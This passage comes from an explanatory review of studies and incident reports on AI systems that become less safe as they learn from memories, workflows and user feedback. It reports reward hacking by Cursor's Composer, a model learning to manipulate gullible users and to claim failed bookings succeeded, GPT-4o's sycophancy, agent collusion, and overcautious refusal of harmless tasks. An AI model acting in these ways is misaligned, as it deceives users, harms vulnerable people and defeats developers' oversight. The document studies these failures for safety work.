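The researchers tested household safety after every 20 steps of learning with the growing memory. The attack success rate rose early, stayed high and never returned to its starting level in any model. In a longer run on web tasks, Qwen3-32B's rate rose from about 52% to just over 55% over more than 800 steps. That is a small change on a test of 657 requests, so the longer run is better evidence that safety did not recover than that it kept falling.

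Memories also make prompts longer, which might weaken safety by itself. To test this, Zhao and colleagues replaced the memories with additional system instructions of about the same length. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Model | Web, before | Web, with memories | Web, longer instructions | Household, before | Household, with memories | Household, longer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
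| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 | 21.2 | 27.9 | 23.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17 | 22 | 17 | 30.1 | 36.8 | 26.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 | 24.5 | 32.3 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 | 15.6 | 24.5 | 16.0 |

Longer instructions had little effect, which suggests that the content of the memories caused most of the decline. However, the extra instructions included clarifications and constraints that might have made the agents more careful, so unrelated text of the same length would be a better control.

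Annotators examined cases in which memories had changed a safe response into an unsafe one. In most of them, the memory contained either a general routine for completing tasks or an action that was harmless in its original setting but dangerous in the new one, such as lighting a fire. But in 18% to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, the memory had mainly corrected the format of the agent's output. Those agents had apparently been safe only because formatting errors stopped them from completing the task, so part of the measured loss of safety came from the agents becoming more competent.

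### Lessons from easy problems

An agent can also learn a lesson from its memories that is right for one kind of task and wrong for another. In *Alignment Tipping Process* (2026, first released in October 2025), Han, Xiong and colleagues study agents that abandon behavior learned in training because recent experience favors something else. The agents' weights stay fixed, but each new prompt includes a record of past decisions and rewards.

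In one test of single agents, an agent could solve mathematics problems by writing code, which lost it 0.7 points, or by reasoning directly, which lost it 0.2. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. Writing code therefore gave a higher expected score than direct reasoning only if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than about 42 percentage points on an easy problem, or 10 percentage points on a hard one.

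The researchers had the agents work on easy problems for up to five rounds, then tested them on hard ones. They also trained two versions of Qwen3-4B, with DPO and GRPO, to use code when appropriate.

| Model | Code use on hard problems (%) | Accuracy on hard problems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6 → 47.1 | 32.5 → 25.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2 → 24.8 | 54.8 → 50.3 |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2 → 28.7 | 62.4 → 49.0 |
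| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3 → 17.2 | 59.2 → 45.2 |

The two specially trained versions started with higher accuracy than the original Qwen model and ended slightly below it. Accuracy moved up and down between rounds, so the fall in code use is the more reliable result. Skipping code made sense on the easy problems. The agents' records contained nothing false, but they came from different tasks.

Han and colleagues also studied groups of eight agents based on Qwen3-8B. In each round, every agent chose whether to collude. If enough agents did, each colluder's capital grew by 20%. If too few did, each colluder lost 20%, while the others kept what they had. All the agents could then see everyone's choices and results.

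When success required four colluders, the original model colluded 76.8% of the time, compared with 57.1% after DPO training against collusion and 35.7% after GRPO training. Over three rounds, collusion increased when success required two or four colluders and fell, often to almost zero, when it required six or eight. The agents followed whatever strategy had recently succeeded, whether or not it agreed with their training.

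The effects of alignment training lasted better in a bargaining game, where the researchers told some agents to push a number up and others to push it down. Over six rounds, agents trained with DPO mostly kept to their roles, while the untrained model and GPT-4.1-mini violated theirs increasingly often. Leaving the number unchanged also counted as a violation, so some of these agents may have been compromising.

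### Forgetting, imitation or a stale objective?

Three explanations could account for these declines, and each calls for different control conditions.

| Explanation | Control conditions | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | Train the weights on harmless examples without rewards, with and without examples of refusals | Safety falls without the refusals and holds with them |
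| Imitation of past successes | Keep the weights fixed and replace memories of completed tasks with unrelated text | Safety returns |
| Stale objective | Keep the same experiences but score them again for the current tasks | Behavior improves |

Forgetting in this sense requires the weights to change, so it can explain the results for Absolute-Zero and perhaps SEAgent, but not the memory experiments. Imitation best fits Zhao and colleagues' results, because memories of harmless tasks reduced safety and longer instructions did not. The mathematics experiment best fits a stale objective, because the agents applied lessons about cost from easy problems to hard ones. Giving other agents a record of hard problems would test that explanation. If they also used code less, the difference between easy and hard problems would not be the cause.

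In another experiment, Shao and colleagues gave seven leading models invented records of past actions and customer ratings, then presented 40 new cases. In one case, the user had been shot, but the records showed poor ratings for sending people to hospital. Gemini-2.5-Pro reassured the user and suggested deep breathing. No model made an unsafe choice without the records, but with them, the share of unsafe choices in one run ranged from 35% for GPT-5 to 98% for Gemini-2.5-Pro.

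These ratings were a poor objective from the start and could do harm without becoming outdated, because they measured customers' satisfaction but not their health. The models may also have copied the actions that appeared most successful without giving much weight to the scores. Researchers could separate these effects by keeping the recorded actions and shuffling the ratings.

A single rating may be enough to start a decline. In a simulated customer service job, an agent's behavior on ten test queries was stable for 50 rounds, then became much less safe by round 60. Between those rounds, the agent granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. One simulation with so few test queries doesn't show how often such sudden changes happen.

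A system can start refusing fewer harmful requests without learning a new preference. AFlow improves an agent's workflow without changing the model's weights. It raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-72B on programming problems from 81.6% to 93.3%, but the refusal rate for malicious-code requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The final workflow generated three answers and selected one, often the most detailed. If the three answers were independent and the workflow chose a refusal only when all three were refusals, the refusal rate would be $0.363^3$, or 4.8%, close to the observed 5.6%. Answers to the same request are rarely independent, so the match may be partly luck, but the calculation shows how a selection rule can remove refusals without any change to the model.

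### How much the defenses recovered

Shao and colleagues tested a simple defense for each of these changes. In the table, safety is the safe rate on HarmBench for weights and the refusal rate on RedCode-Gen for memory and workflow.

| What changed | Defense | Points lost | Points recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (Absolute-Zero, general 7B) | DPO on 1,000 safety comparisons | 4.5 | 3.25 |
| Memory (SE-Agent) | Instruction to treat memories only as a reference | 45.0 | 12.5 |
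| Workflow (AFlow) | Instruction to avoid choosing unsafe answers | 30.7 | 7.5 |

The gain from DPO was 13 more safe responses out of 400, which could be chance. The instruction about memories had a clearer effect and did not reduce SE-Agent's success on software problems. In the experiment with customer ratings, similar instructions reduced unsafe choices from 71.8% to 51.4% on average.

Agents that build or import tools had other security problems. In 25 cases where an agent created a tool and then reused it, the eight models behaved unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. When the researchers hid malicious code in popular software projects, no model refused to turn the projects into tools more than 7.3% of the time. Explicitly telling the models to check for danger raised the best refusal rate to 69.0%. Because these tests did not compare the agents with an earlier state, they do not show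 that learning made the agents less secure.

Zhao and colleagues found that adding memories of refusals greatly reduced the rise in unsafe behavior, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks because they refused too often. Agents can apparently apply a memory of a refusal to the wrong situation as easily as a memory of a success.

Shao and colleagues also recommend testing every change before it takes effect and keeping earlier versions so developers can restore them. Developers who update a popular assistant also need these safeguards, as OpenAI found in April 2025.

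### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update changed the model's weights using reinforcement learning with several reward signals, including a new one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in less than a year.

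OpenAI began releasing the update on April 24 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded the behavior was unacceptable. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

The update had passed most of OpenAI's checks. Its automated test results generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI chose the favorable measurements over the testers' impressions and released the update.

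OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including the new ratings signal, memory updates and fresher data, had looked beneficial separately but may have combined to cause the sycophancy. OpenAI believes these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believes user ratings probably amplified the shift, because people sometimes favor agreeable answers. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI statement from the same week, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

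OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and allow concerns about behavior to block a release even when measurements look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, introduce an optional early testing phase for users, and revise how it uses feedback so that it favors long-term satisfaction. These changes affect how OpenAI chooses and checks its training signal, because collecting more of the same ratings would not have solved the problem.

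### Training on simulated users

A few months earlier, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had studied what such ratings can teach a model. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with safety training. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, who gave its responses a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They then updated its weights using Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a method that learns from individual good and bad responses instead of pairs. The updated model talked with users in the next round, so each round of feedback was on the latest model's responses.

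They built four settings, each with a weakness in the ratings:

- In therapy conversations, users approved when the model supported harmful desires.
- In booking tasks, users could not see when a booking had failed.
- In conversations about risky choices, users who took the risk had a good experience and gave better ratings afterward.
- In political conversations, users preferred agreement.

Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds in all four settings. For example, the model learned to encourage drug use and violence, and to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful. The researchers acknowledge that the setting with risky choices was unrealistic.

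In a more plausible version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful advice. The model learned to identify those users from their descriptions and behaved normally with everyone else. The descriptions implied that these users were gullible, but the model could also learn to target them from other cues.

Average approval can hide harm to a small group of users. Suppose 98% of users approve of good advice 70% of the time, while the other 2% approve of it 30% of the time and of harmful advice 90% of the time. Giving everyone good advice earns an average approval rate of 69.2%. Giving harmful advice only to the vulnerable 2% raises it to 70.4%. A developer comparing the two versions would see a small improvement in approval.

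Williams and colleagues found that standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the change, especially when only 2% of users were vulnerable. Adding ordinary safety data to the training improved the model's scores on those tests but barely reduced harmful behavior in the therapy setting, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk users out of booking.

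### What incidents and simulations can establish

An incident report can show that a failure happened in a real product, which checks missed it, and how long the developer took to reverse it. OpenAI's accounts give useful detail on all three. But they can't show how much user ratings contributed to the failure, because OpenAI's update changed several things at once and the accounts include no comparison with a version trained without those ratings. Incident reports also can't show how common such failures are, because companies choose what to publish and may never notice a problem that affects few users.

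In simulations, Williams and colleagues show that exploitable ratings are enough to produce targeted manipulation in the models they trained, and Zhao and colleagues show that harmless memories are enough to make agents less safe. These experiments don't measure how often either problem occurs in deployed systems, which depends on how real people give feedback and what other rewards and safeguards developers use. Most of the experiments also used models much weaker than today's best.

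A randomized trial on a live product can test a controlled change on real users. At Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict which chatbot responses users would give a heart emoji. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average scores correlated at 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts, so it predicted this kind of approval well.

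They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, but gave the heart score a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, hearts increased by 9.7% with a weight of 0.1 and 28% with a weight of 0.3. Only about one response in a thousand normally gets a heart, so even the larger increase means roughly one more heart for every 3,600 responses.

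Helpfulness scores fell further as the weight on hearts increased, and safety scores fell with either weight. When training optimized too strongly for hearts, the model repeatedly ended its responses with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!". Users often leave a heart at the end of a friendly conversation, which may be why the model learned to say goodbye. The reward model could predict hearts accurately and still be a poor measure of helpfulness.

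### Products retrained on user behavior

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer project at Meta to train AI characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Between July 2024 and April 2025, Meta released eight versions, roughly one every five weeks. After each release, the developers collected new conversations, asked trained annotators to compare responses, refitted the reward models and updated the chat model's weights.

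Seven of the eight versions increased engagement in week-long randomized tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth of engagement and 19.4% in depth. The characters also got better at following instructions over the project, and violations fell from 26.6% to 5.8%.

Nie and colleagues based the main reward on annotators' preferences because they found raw user behavior too noisy. They used predictions of whether users would continue a conversation or give a thumbs-up to help select training examples. They also filtered out comparisons in which the two responses differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model would not simply learn to favor length or emojis. Their results show that repeated updates can keep improving a chosen measure. But a conversation that keeps people engaged isn't necessarily good for them, and a week is too short to reveal many slower effects.

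Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, updates its models much more often. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and learns from whether the programmer accepts it. The company takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next update. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

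$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model earns the most reward by making a suggestion only when it has more than a 25% chance of being accepted. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of opportunities stayed the same, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% ($0.79 \times 1.28 = 1.01$). The main benefit was fewer unwanted interruptions, which the reward encourages.

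Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, an agent that carries out larger programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, which Daily Dose of DS dates to March 2026, reports that the company can release a new version as often as every five hours. Each update changes Composer's weights using rewards based on how users respond to its work, and must pass automated tests before release. In a live comparison, 2.28% more of the agent's edits remained in users' code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

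Composer also learned to exploit the rewards. The developers had discarded examples in which it made an invalid tool request, such as a faulty command to read a file. Composer began making them on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a penalty. The developers fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures.

Composer's developers also based part of the reward on the edits it made, so it could avoid a penalty for bad code by asking a question instead of writing code. Asking for clarification is often useful, but nothing in the reward limited how often Composer did it, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. The developers noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

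In both cases the feedback was only hours old and came from real users of nearly the same version of the model. The problem was how the developers turned that feedback into a reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such exploits easier to detect, since people trying to get work done will notice a model that isn't helping. That is plausible for broken tools and missing edits, which affect users right away, but less plausible for a security flaw that nobody discovers for months, or for flattery that users enjoy.
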